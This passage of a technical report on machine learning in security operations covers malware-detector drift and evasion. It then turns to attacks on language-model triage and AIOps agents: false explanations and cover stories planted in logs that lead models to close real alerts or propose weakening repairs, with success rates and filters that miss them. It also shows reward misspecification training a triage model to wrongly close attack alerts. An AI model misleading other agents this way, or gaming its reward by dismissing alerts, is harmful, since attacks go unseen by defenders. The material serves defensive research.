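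Canale applied this method to BODMAS, a public dataset describing 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. Canale trained a model built from decision trees on the first three months of data, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and retrained a second version every month. Results from selected months show how the two versions performed.

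| Month | AUC, fixed model | Recall, fixed model | False-positive rate, fixed model | Recall, retrained | False-positive rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 98.5% | 0.35% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 96.2% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
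| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

The AUC, which measures ranking, never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold set to give 0.1% false positives gave 0.35% in January and 0.62% in February. January had a slightly better AUC than November but a false-positive rate seven times higher.

The AUC cannot show this kind of failure clearly. If every file's score rose by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but more harmless files would cross the threshold. Even if February's extra 0.52% of harmless files had outscored all the malware, the AUC would have fallen by only about 0.005. But a similar rise would be serious for the hypothetical company, because even tripling its false alarms would make it too costly to isolate laptops automatically.

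The team should therefore watch the alert rate, the share of events that cross the threshold. Because attacks are rare, the alert rate is nearly equal to the false-positive rate, and the team can measure it every day without waiting for analysts to label events. If false alarms tripled at the company, the number of flags would rise from 116 a day to 316, which the team would easily notice.

A fall in recall is much harder to see this way. If attackers learned to evade half of the attacks the detector now catches, the daily count would drop from 116 flags to 108, which is within the normal variation of about 11. To detect such a fall, the team has to run simulated attacks regularly and check whether the detector flags them.

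Recall can also mislead if it is the only measure the team checks. *CITADEL* (2025) compares its own method with an earlier one that keeps retraining on selected new samples. On one Android dataset, the earlier method increasingly labelled harmless apps as malware after 2017. It missed almost no malware, but only because it flagged so many apps.

*LFreeDA* (2025) reports collecting newer samples because the BODMAS malware was already more than five years old. The BODMAS result is good evidence that a stable AUC can hide a drifting threshold, but the error could be much larger or smaller in a current product.

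### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds disguised attacks to the training data. For each malicious example, the trainer searches the set of permitted changes Δ(*x*) for the version that the model gets most wrong, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of the average of [max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*g*θ(*x*′), *y*)],

where *y* is the correct label and *L* is the size of the error. The model therefore learns to resist the changes in Δ(*x*), and the result depends heavily on which changes the trainer includes.

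Li and colleagues found that training on recent malware altered by the MalGuise attack cut the attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1%, with little loss of recall on ordinary malware. Altering the older malware in the training set as well cut the rate to 3.2%. But this step reduced malware detection by 32–44% and required 76.8 times the training resources, so it would be a poor choice for almost any SOC. Training against the PGD attack cut its success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%. Training against one attack did not protect against the other.

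McFadden and colleagues had more success in extending protection to other attacks. A detector trained against their agent kept the success rates of both that agent and an older attack below 17%, even when the attackers had full access. A detector trained against the older attack was over five times as vulnerable to the agent. However, the protection weakened as attackers became able to make kinds of changes that the defender had not trained on. A team that uses adversarial training should train against the strongest realistic attack it can run, then test the detector with a different one.

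### Varied detectors

A company can also run different kinds of detectors, such as one that reads raw bytes and one that watches what a program does. The benefit depends on how the authority policy combines them. Suppose two detectors each use the company's stricter setting and make independent mistakes. If software isolates a laptop only when both flag it, recall falls from 80% to 64%, but false isolations almost disappear. The daily gain from isolating immediately rises from $30,000 to about $64,000. Analysts would review events that only one detector flagged, including up to about 200 false alarms a day.

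An attacker then has to fool only one detector to avoid immediate isolation, but both to avoid review. Assuming that the detectors fail independently is optimistic. McFadden and colleagues' agent beat seven detectors of several designs, which shared a weakness because they all examined apps without running them. More encouragingly, most VirusTotal engines that had flagged the original apps still flagged the modified ones.

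### Retraining

Monthly retraining gave mixed results on BODMAS. It raised recall in most of the later months and helped with malware from families absent from the original training data. Those families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the model without retraining caught 70–96% of their samples, compared with 97–99% of samples from known families. But retraining barely reduced January's false alarms. In July it raised recall from 96.2% to 99.5% but tripled the false-positive rate. In February it cut false alarms sharply but also lowered recall. The team therefore has to set the threshold again after every update, using recent data that the model has not trained on.

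Labeling new samples takes the most work in retraining a detector. An expert has to take each new program apart or run it for some time in an isolated environment, as Li and colleagues observe. Active learning reduces this work by choosing the samples whose labels would help the model most. However, McFadden and colleagues found that updating a hardened detector this way restored its accuracy but weakened its resistance to evasion. They preserved both by combining active learning with further adversarial training. A team that retrains without repeating the evasion test may not notice that the detector has become easier to evade.

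### Abstention on unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also pass an input to an analyst instead of classifying it when the input looks unlike its training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests whether attackers can get past two methods for doing this.

CADE, the first method, uses a neural network to place similar files close together. It measures a file's distance *d* from the centre of each class, harmless and malicious, and compares it with *m*, the median distance for that class's training files. The score is |*d* − *m*| / (*bm*), where *b* is a constant. A file that scores high for both classes counts as unfamiliar. Transcendent calculates, for each class, the share of training files that fit the class no better than the new file. If the verdict is "harmless", it multiplies the harmless share by one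 minus the malicious share, and a low product means the file is unfamiliar.

The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training data and applied one fixed set of changes to every file. In the BODMAS dataset, the attacker could increase the values of only 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the files. Small increases still fooled the classifier alone 78% of the time, and large ones fooled it 100% of the time. To evade the whole system, a file also had to avoid ranking among the 500 most unfamiliar files, which analysts would inspect.

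Larger changes to malware eventually became less effective at evading CADE, because they made the malware unlike anything in the training data. Transcendent was easier to fool with large changes. It measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes, so malware altered enough to lie far on the harmless side can seem typical. Abstention therefore helps against evasion in some designs, but not reliably in all of them.

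An attacker may also keep the changes to malware small enough that a drift monitor misses them. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) tested this, measuring drift with the population stability index. Analysts commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable. In one series of runs, relaxing the limit on changes increased the index only from 0.048 to 0.090, so a monitor using that rule would not have issued an alert. But with changes this small, the attack succeeded in only 2.6–3.5% of cases.

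Abstention takes up analysts' time. The 500 files were 8% of the month's total in BODMAS. If the hypothetical company abstained on 8% of its 200,000 daily events, analysts would face 16,000 extra cases a day. Abstaining on 8% of flagged events would add only about nine and prevent some wrongful isolations, but it would not help with attacks the detector never flagged. Where software closes alerts, the team should apply abstention to the alerts the software is about to close, because closing one by mistake hides an attack.

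### A test plan with pass marks

The pass mark should come from the action. Under the earlier threshold rule, acting at once pays if real attacks per false alarm exceed *W*/*D*, the cost of a wrongful action divided by the cost of delay. When attacks make up a small proportion *p* of events, a detector with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* passes if

*r* > (*W*/*D*) × (*f*/*p*).

The company's figures, with *p* at 0.01%, give these limits.

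| Action | *W*/*D* | Highest false-positive rate at 80% recall | Lowest recall at a false-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 0.1 | 0.08% | 50% |
| Isolate it and disable the user's account everywhere | 0.4 | 0.02% | No recall is high enough |
| Shut down a production database | 4 | 0.002% | No recall is high enough |

In the evasion test, a red team should alter known attacks without breaking them, using a fixed number of attempts and no more feedback than a real intruder would get. The company's detector may isolate laptops only if its recall stays above 50%, so it can lose at most 37.5% of the attacks it normally catches. It would pass with a loss like MalGuise's 13%, which would leave recall at about 70%, but fail with one like the Android agent's 78.8%, which would leave 17%. The test is deliberately hard because it assumes that every attacker adapts.

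In the held-out test, the team leaves out one attack type at a time and sets the pass mark according to how many new attacks it expects. If the detector's recall fell from 80% on known types to about 21% on new ones, the same proportional drop as for Canale's tuned rules, the company could still isolate laptops automatically as long as new types made up no more than half of all attacks. A small test can be enough to show that recall is above 50%, since catching 15 of 20 independent attacks establishes this with 95% confidence.

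The drift test applies a fixed threshold to several later months of data. The worst month has to pass, because an average would hide a bad month like February 2020. The company allows a false-positive rate of at most 0.08% on laptops.

The team should then put the worst recall and the worst false-positive rate into the formula together. A recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.07% each pass alone but fail together, because that rate requires a recall above 70%. If the detector fails, the team can raise the threshold and repeat all the tests, or leave the action to an analyst.

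Closing alerts automatically requires a much stricter standard. Under the earlier rule, fewer than one in 2,500 closed alerts may be real attacks. To show this with 95% confidence, analysts would have to check about 7,500 randomly chosen closures and find no attacks. At $20 each, the checks would cost about $150,000, and analysts would have to repeat them after a major change in the model or the attacks. The company can justify this expense only for a common type of alert, where the savings from automatic closure would soon cover it.

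## Protecting language-model triage from misleading evidence

A language model that triages alerts reads text that the attacker helped to write. When a thief tries to log in as an accounts clerk, he chooses the user name and the browser description his program sends. The email service records both, and the model reads them as evidence about him. An intruder who is already inside can also choose file names, command lines and the reason given in a request for emergency access.

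A language model processes the meaning of text in log fields, so an excuse written in a user name can affect how it judges an alert. Other detectors match these fields against patterns or turn them into numbers, so what the excuse says doesn't influence them. The language model also receives the company's instructions and the contents of the logs as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. An attacker can therefore try to disguise the attack and also write text that leads the model to dismiss the alert.

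Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the defender's own logging delivers the attacker's text to the model, so the attacker needs no separate way to send it. A single hostile request to a website can contain both the attack and the words meant to excuse it, and the SIEM stores them together.

### Instructions and false explanations

Misleading evidence in a log can include an embedded instruction, such as to classify an event as harmless, or a false explanation, such as that the IT department approved the event. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a log, because a log entry is never a legitimate source of them, but it can't ignore every explanation, because many are true. For example, engineers use emergency access during outages and record the reason.

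Pandey and Bhujang tested both on gpt-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, using 120 synthetic malicious log entries for each combination of attack, task and defence. Orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify a malicious entry as harmless. Fake messages from SOC staff, which combined an order with a false reason to obey it, succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defences.

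Labelling each field and telling the model that its contents were untrusted cut the rate from 68% to 15%. Also restricting the model to a fixed set of answers did not reduce it further, and the rate with both measures was 33%. The restriction applies after the model has read the false claim, so it limits the form of the answer without preventing the claim from affecting the model's judgement.

Summaries were easier to corrupt than verdicts. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by an official-looking conclusion, corrupted 96% of summaries without defences and 38% with restricted answers. The corrupted summaries produced without defences usually left out the attack or played it down instead of calling it harmless, so a program that checked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. An analyst who approves actions after reading only the summary would also be misled,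 which makes human oversight a weaker protection.

Across all tasks and attacks, the strongest defence reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. The study covers one model and no real logs, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current product would perform. Its lesson about test design should hold for longer. The researchers also built a simulated analyst based on earlier publications. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but none succeeded against the real model. A vendor that tests only direct orders may therefore be reporting success against an attack that has largely stopped working.

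### Log entries that led to harmful repairs

False explanations can also make software take harmful actions. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied AIOps agents, which use language models to diagnose and repair faults in online services. These agents read the same kinds of telemetry as a SOC's agents and have similar power to change systems.

The attackers in this study knew nothing about the agent and could use only the application's public interface. But applications usually log failed requests along with some of what the user sent, so the attackers could put their own text in the error logs by sending requests that failed. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggested a matching repair that would weaken the system by installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with known flaws, or loosening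 a security setting.

The researchers ran 180 trials with three test applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed or carried out the repair the attacker intended. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Another language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 they checked by hand.

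Both models are now old. The newer one resisted somewhat better, which suggests that later models may improve further, but an attack success rate of 84% is still very high. The rate also varied with the type of telemetry. It was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel-booking application where outsiders' text could reach the agent only inside web addresses, whose encoding garbled it. In a separate test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, and the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

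The researchers tried ten well-known embedded instructions in the setting where their own attack had worked best, and none succeeded. In more than half of these runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. A false explanation in the log is harder to reject because it appears to supply the cause and repair that the agent was assigned to find.

General-purpose filters did little to stop the attack. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2, which look for embedded instructions and similar attacks, missed every false explanation. A research filter called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged harmless text by mistake, so a team that measured only false alarms would have rated them highly.

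Human approval also protects less than it seems to. The agents often added true details that the outsiders had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, to the false diagnosis, so a reviewer would see a recommendation that fitted the company's system. To catch the deception, the reviewer has to trace the diagnosis back to the log entry and ask who could have written it.

The authority policy can limit the damage by controlling where the details of an action come from. For example, it can let software return a service to the last version that staff approved, but never let it install anything from a source named in a log. The model can still choose badly from a fixed list of permitted actions. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, false claims of authority led the model to recommend no action on 20% of attacks even when it could choose only among three prepared recommendations.

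### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. The program then builds a template for each type of entry that contains such a field, using a language model to write the matching rules for loosely structured logs.

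When deployed, AIOpsShield compares each log entry with the templates and replaces text from outsiders with a label such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user name caused 500 errors. The original logs remain intact for people to inspect.

The setup produced 228 templates for the three applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, but they had not redesigned the attacks to get around it. In 36 runs on faults without an attack, the agent completed 18 tasks without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. That is too few runs to rule out a modest loss of performance.

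AIOpsShield protects only the inputs identified during its setup. An overlooked field, or an entry with no regular structure, can still carry an outsider's text to the agent. The defence also does not cover a compromised tool, a corrupted software supplier or an intruder who can write to fields that outsiders cannot reach. The last gap matters most to a SOC, which often starts work after an intruder has got in.

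The design also assumes that the agent has little use for text from users. This is reasonable for finding out why a service crashed, but in security the text is often the evidence. If the software replaces a web address with a label, the model no longer receives any database commands hidden in it. If it replaces the body of an email, the model cannot judge whether the email is phishing. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against language-model agents in SOCs, but they tested neither the attack nor the defence there.

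A SOC could keep part of the benefit by checking the original field with fixed rules and passing only the findings to the model. The model would receive "User 12" and a note that the web address matched a known type of attack. This would keep an excuse in the address from reaching the model, but it would also remove any clue that the rules were not written to find.

### Triage errors without an attacker's help

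A triage model can close alerts about real attacks even when nobody has written a persuasive excuse for them. Canale measured this in the two-day simulation used earlier to compare human and automatic response. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, plus background such as a person's role and working hours. It was instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. It returned a verdict, a confidence and the events it had relied on. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

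Canale tested two Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Without triage, analysts would have received 32.7 false positives a day. Both models cut this by about 90%, flash-lite to 2.7 and Gemini 4 to 3.3. But of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, flash-lite left 17 (44%) with no open alert and Gemini 4 left 12 (31%), so analysts would not have known about those attacks.

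Gemini 4's closures far exceeded the earlier limit of one real attack per 2,500 closed alerts. It closed about 44 false positives and at least 21 alerts that showed an attack, so about a third of its closures were mistakes. The simulation exaggerates this share because its attacks are unrealistically frequent. Even if attacks were a hundred times rarer and the model erred at the same rate, about one closure in 210 would miss an attack, which is more than ten times the limit.

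The models passed two checks despite these errors, because a model can consistently draw the wrong conclusion from real events. They never cited an event that was missing from the evidence, and a repeat of the triage stage gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

Letting the model look up more evidence helped only partly. When Gemini 4 could search records itself, it lost 9 attacks instead of 12, but false positives nearly tripled to 9.3 a day. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark where agents search a live SIEM, also argues that access to tools does not make an investigation reliable. It cites earlier work in which models checking their own conclusions often failed to correct unsupported ones.

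*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found the opposite error. Models tended to flag a lot of harmless activity as possible attacks, apparently because of odd names and high volumes. When they correctly identified an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate.

The difference may come from the tasks and instructions. Canale's prompt warned the model that suspicious-looking but legitimate activity was common, which may have made it more likely to close alerts. The model also received only alerts that other detectors had already selected. Buyers therefore can't assume that a model will err in the same direction on their own alerts, and have to measure both false alarms and real attacks whose alerts the model wrongly closes.

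The test also has to be large enough. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a language-model triage agent, but the test had only six synthetic alerts. An agent that was right 61% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

### Cover stories

Canale then tested how much an attacker could add to these errors. He ran the same cases with and without fixed instruction strings. Even when the strings filled every field the attacker could write to, flash-lite closed only one case because of them. Gemini 4 closed none and judged some cases more severely.

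A second attacker, another language model, wrote text for the fields that the intruder controlled, was told whether the target had closed the case, and revised the text to try again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as claims that an engineer had permission to debug a service or that a command was a routine health check. The instruction to treat fields as untrusted data did not prevent this, because a cover story contains no orders for the model to refuse.

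| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases that the attacker targeted | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed after four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed after eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |

When the attacker had four attempts, cover stories worked about twice as often on flash-lite as on Gemini 4, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the gap. Stronger evidence of a difference is that further attempts kept working on flash-lite, while attempts after the first did not help the attacker on Gemini 4.

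The 17% for Gemini 4 is also far below the 84% that Pasquini and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show this. Canale's model was judging whether activity was hostile and had a warning about untrusted fields, whereas the operations agents were looking for a repair and found one in the logs. Among the studies here, only Canale's tried to mislead a model as recent as Gemini 4, and it did so in a simulation. Across the studies, plausible claims worked better than crude orders.

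Unlike the simulated attacker, a real intruder would rarely see each verdict, although he could infer something from whether the SOC locked him out. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) warns that attackers can also study commercial products offline if every customer receives the same built-in prompt. Practising on the live system is risky. More than 80% of the attempts in Canale's test made the model call the case malicious, so repeated odd excuses from one account could trigger an alert.

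The most direct defence is to check the claim against a record the intruder cannot change. If a command line cites a maintenance ticket, software can check whether the ticket exists, covers that machine and belongs to that engineer. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model list the fields that support any verdict of "harmless". A fixed rule could then keep the alert open if the intruder could have written all of those fields.

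Misleading evidence remains a problem after containment, when a model helps reconstruct what happened. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes small demonstrations in which notes planted in seized evidence misled models running on local machines. The risk is greatest when the model reads material that the examiner has no time to read, or when the examiner could check something that the model never receives. Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events was large enough to create the first situation, though nothing suggests that planted text misled its investigation. The paper recommends treating a model's output as a hypothesis to verify.

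### A policy that limits what the model may close

Since no defence made the models reliably resistant, it is safer to limit how many attacks a mistaken verdict can hide. Canale built a four-step authority policy for this purpose. It uses the risk score, from 0 to 1, that fusion gives each person or machine.

1. A rare and severe signal, such as a program escaping from the container that isolates it, goes straight to analysts.
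2. Any other alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model reads the remaining alerts and returns a verdict and a confidence for each.
4. The software closes an alert only if the verdict is "benign" and the stated confidence is at least 0.9. All other alerts go to analysts.

A cover story can influence only the alerts that reach the third step, because fixed calculations decide the first two.

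In three simulated two-day runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4 as the model, all 25 reached analysts, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The model's judgments had not improved. It closed 170 alerts, 109 of which included attack activity in the evidence it was given. The attacks stayed visible because fusion passed evidence to linked people and machines, which left each attack with at least one other open alert. This created more work, since each detected attack opened an average of 4.3 case files, compared with 2.2 for a version that did not pass evidence along.

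Canale also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. Without the limits on risk and confidence, Gemini 4 would have missed four attacks. Better detection upstream made a larger difference. In one run, analysts received 37% of all attacks when simpler detectors supplied the model and 67% when the full pipeline did, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. Skipping the model for high-risk alerts, instead of overruling it afterwards, cut calls to the model by 19% without changing any outcome.

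The policy's effect can be written as a product. If *e* is the share of detected attacks that depend on the model, and *l* is the share of those that the model loses, then

share of detected attacks lost = *e* × *l*.

Without the policy, every detected attack depends on the model, so *e* is 1. In these runs, the policy and the extra alerts reduced *e* to 25/127, or about 20%. The value of *l* still depends on the model and on how well an attacker can mislead it. Even if *l* rose to 100%, about four out of five detected attacks would still reach analysts.

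| Model | Attacks lost, out of 25 | Share of all 127 detected attacks | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 0% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 0.8% | 11.1 |
| Small model that Canale trained | 15 | 11.8% | 2.2 |
| Hypothetical model that confidently closes every alert it may | 25 | 19.7% | Not measured |

The confidence limit never stopped the small model, because its stated confidence was always 0.9. A persuasive cover story can also defeat that limit by making the model both wrong and confident. In the earlier test of cover stories, adding the risk and confidence limits cut the attacker's success rate on flash-lite after eight attempts from 56% to 30%. The risk limit is the sounder protection because it does not depend on the model's self-assessment.

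Gemini 4 originally lost none of 25 attacks, but it lost four in three more simulated worlds that Canale generated after fixing the design. Two of the four were of types held out from tuning. The detectors had found 128 attacks in these worlds, and if a fifth of them again depended on the model, it lost about one in six of those. Even the original result is statistically compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%.

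The adaptive attacker had few opportunities against the full pipeline, because only eight of the 25 exposed attacks contained a field that the intruder could write. The attacker targeted seven of these with up to four rounds of cover stories and erased none. In two cases Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert, which the intruder's text could not reach, stayed open. The eighth attack disappeared without any added text when the model judged it again, because Gemini 4 does not always give the same answer to the same input. Seven attempts are too few to show that the defence would hold, since an attacker with a true success rate of about 35% would still fail all seven times in about one test out of 20.

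The limit on *e* also has to work against an intruder who knows about it. The risk score halves every six hours without new evidence, so someone who works slowly may keep an attack below 0.9 and leave it to the model. An intruder can also use a noisy decoy to fill the analysts' queue with alerts that the model is not allowed to close. The policy does not help with attacks that the detectors miss, which were 82 of 209 in the first three runs.

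A team can estimate *e* before it chooses a model by replaying past incidents and simulated attacks and counting those in which the policy would let a model close every alert. It can then calculate the highest *l* at which the savings from using a model would still cover the losses from missed attacks. At its stricter setting, the hypothetical company flags 16 real attacks and 100 false alarms a day. A model that closed every false alarm would save 100 reviews at $20 each, or $2,000 a day. A missed attack costs $50,000, so the savings would cover one every 25 days. If a fifth of the 16 daily attacks depended on the model, that would be about 80 attacks in 25 days, so the model could miss no more than about one in 80.

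To show a loss rate that low with 95% confidence, the company would have to test about 240 attacks that depend on the model and lose none. Canale's 25 attacks are far too few, and the four losses in the later worlds suggest that the rate is higher. Until it has such evidence, the company can use the model to put the least suspicious alerts at the end of the queue, where an analyst still reads them.

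## Setting the objective the machine is trained to pursue

A triage model can dismiss alerts about real attacks even when nobody misleads it, because its training may have rewarded closing alerts. The objective is the score a system learns to maximise. It is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best is not what supervisors want. Accuracy and good data do not prevent this. Suppose a model correctly estimates that an alert has a 30% chance of being an attack. An analyst with that estimate would investigate, but a model that loses points for every open alert would score higher by closing it.

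The danger is greatest with scores that are easy to measure. A triage agent scored on how few alerts remain open can get a perfect score by closing all of them, including those for the hypothetical company's 16 real attacks a day. A response agent scored on how few machines an intruder controls may get a perfect score by disconnecting every machine, which makes the network unusable. Supervisors took for granted that the agents would deal with real attacks and keep the network running, but neither score measures this.

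### The incentive in a triage reward

Canale describes a reward in enough detail to calculate what it encourages. He trained his small triage model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, in two stages. First, in supervised training, the model learned to reproduce correct answers to alerts from simulated worlds. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each alert, a program scored them against the simulator's record of events, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

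The table shows the points for each verdict and the average score when an alert has probability *p* of being an attack. It leaves out the extra points for citing the right evidence.

| Verdict | Harmless alert | Real attack | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | +1 | −1 | 1 − 2*p* |
| Needs review | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5*p* |
| Malicious | −0.5 | +1 | 1.5*p* − 0.5 |

If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing the alert scores better than asking for a review when 1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4. A model that maximized this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Above 50%, "malicious" scores better than "needs review", so asking for a review scores best only between 40% and 50%.

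The reward also makes a missed attack one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary review. Closing a harmless alert earns 1 point more than reviewing it, and reviewing a real attack earns 1.5 points more than closing it. For the hypothetical company, a missed attack costs 2,500 times as much as a review, so it should close an alert only if the probability of an attack is below 0.04%. That is a thousandth of the 40% limit this reward implies. A team can make this comparison for any proposed reward before training.

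### Results of the training runs

To see how the model handled unfamiliar attacks, Canale trained versions of it without the ten held-out attack types. He then tested them on 83 alerts from four of those types, along with familiar attacks and false positives.

| Training | Held-out attack alerts closed | Familiar attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of supervised training | 36% | 11% | 89% |
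| Two rounds of supervised training | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One supervised round, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |

All six reinforcement-learning runs wrongly closed more attack alerts of both kinds than the model they started from. Even a run with a penalty for diverging too far from that model closed 71% of the held-out attack alerts. A second round of supervised training sharply reduced wrongful closures and still removed almost as many false positives as before.

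The percentages for held-out attacks depend heavily on one type of attack. Of the 83 alerts, 56 concerned someone using emergency access when there was no emergency. The model closed 25 of these after one supervised round and 10 after two. After reinforcement learning with the original reward, it closed between 41 and 55. The results are good evidence that training can make a model wrongly close more of these alerts, but they don't reliably estimate how often a model would close alerts for new attacks in general.

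Canale suggests that the model learned to close whatever it judged less than 40% likely to be an attack, and that it gave unfamiliar attacks the lowest probabilities. He calls this an untested hypothesis, because nobody can read the model's internal estimate of *p*. A result from a single run complicates the hypothesis, because reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% when training included every attack type. Canale suggests that the reward may move the model towards a particular closure rate, whether it starts above or below that rate, which would fit the hypothesis but would not prove it.

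In the complete pipeline, too, reinforcement learning did better than a single round of supervised training, missing 4 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's verdict, compared with 15. A model trained for two supervised rounds missed none, but it let through 10.2 false positives a day. It is safest to test each trained version on held-out attacks, over several training runs, before choosing one.

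### Why a larger penalty did not reliably help

An obvious remedy is to penalize closing an attack more heavily. Canale raised the penalty from 1 to 5, so that closing should be the better choice only when 1 − 6*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 15%. When he repeated two of the runs with this penalty, the share of held-out attacks that were closed fell from 57% to 43% in one and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

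Part of the reason lies in the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each answer with the other answers to the same alert, using

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that, for a real attack, seven of the eight answers ask for review and one closes the alert. With a penalty of 1, the average is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so the closure has an advantage of −2.47. Raising the penalty to 5 changes the average to −0.19 and the standard deviation to 1.94, but the advantage is still −2.47. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the larger penalty whenever a group contains only two different scores.

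If all eight answers wrongly close the alert for an attack and score the same, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from its most consistent mistakes, however large the penalty. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run had any effect on the model, so a few alerts determined the outcome. A team that raises a penalty has to check that the model's behaviour changed, because the increase may have had little effect.

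The model's stated confidence was useless because it was always 0.9. Every answer in the supervised training examples gave that figure, and the model learned to repeat it. The reward gave no points for accurate confidence, so reinforcement learning did not directly train the model to change it. Canale recommends leaving confidence out of the training answers, calculating it from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training, but he did not test this.

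### Network defenders in the CAGE challenges

Researchers have studied rewards for whole-network defence mainly in simulators. The best known is the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE), a set of four scenarios from The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership. According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), the first two scenarios are set in a corporate network and the third in a network of drones.

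Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second challenge, CAGE 2. The agent defends a factory's network, which has user machines, supporting servers and an operational section that keeps production going. The agent cannot directly see which machines the attacker controls. It receives a partial description of the network's state, with four bits for each of 13 machines. At each step it chooses one of 145 actions, such as examining a machine, setting a decoy, removing an intruder who lacks full control, or restoring a machine to a clean state. The attacker starts with one user machine and tries to reach the operational server.

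The reward at each step is

*R* = −0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *b* − 10*i*,

where *h* is the number of ordinary machines and *s* the number of servers under the attacker's full control. If the agent restores a machine, *b* is 1, and if the attacker disrupts the operational server, *i* is 1. Otherwise both are 0. The formula subtracts 1 from *h* because the agent can't remove the attacker from the starting machine. The best possible total is zero.

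These penalties imply trade-offs that a factory's managers might not accept. Restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving an intruder in control of an ordinary machine for ten steps. Restoring an ordinary machine that an intruder controls therefore lowers the score in the last few steps of an exercise, unless the intruder would have used it to go further. One disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as leaving an intruder in control of an ordinary machine for 100 steps.

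The total also doesn't show how the agent behaved. One leading entry averaged between −11.8 and −11.0 over 100 steps against an attacker that knew the shortest route to the server. A score of −11 in a single exercise could come from one disruption of the factory and one restored machine, or from 11 restored machines and no disruption.

The program can also fail to calculate the reward its designers intended. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several defensive actions in CAGE 2 did not work as intended and that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. An agent trained on the faulty version could score well partly because the simulator did not count some of the attacker's successes.

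### Simple and detailed rewards

CAGE 2 uses a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback on many states and actions. A sparse reward gives points only in a few situations, such as when the whole network is clean. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but the designer must assign a value to every state and action they cover.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) compared the two approaches in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. Each network had between 2 and 50 machines arranged in a line. The attacker tried to take over another machine in 90% of steps and always succeeded. The agent could scan the network, restore a machine and, in some tests, place a decoy.

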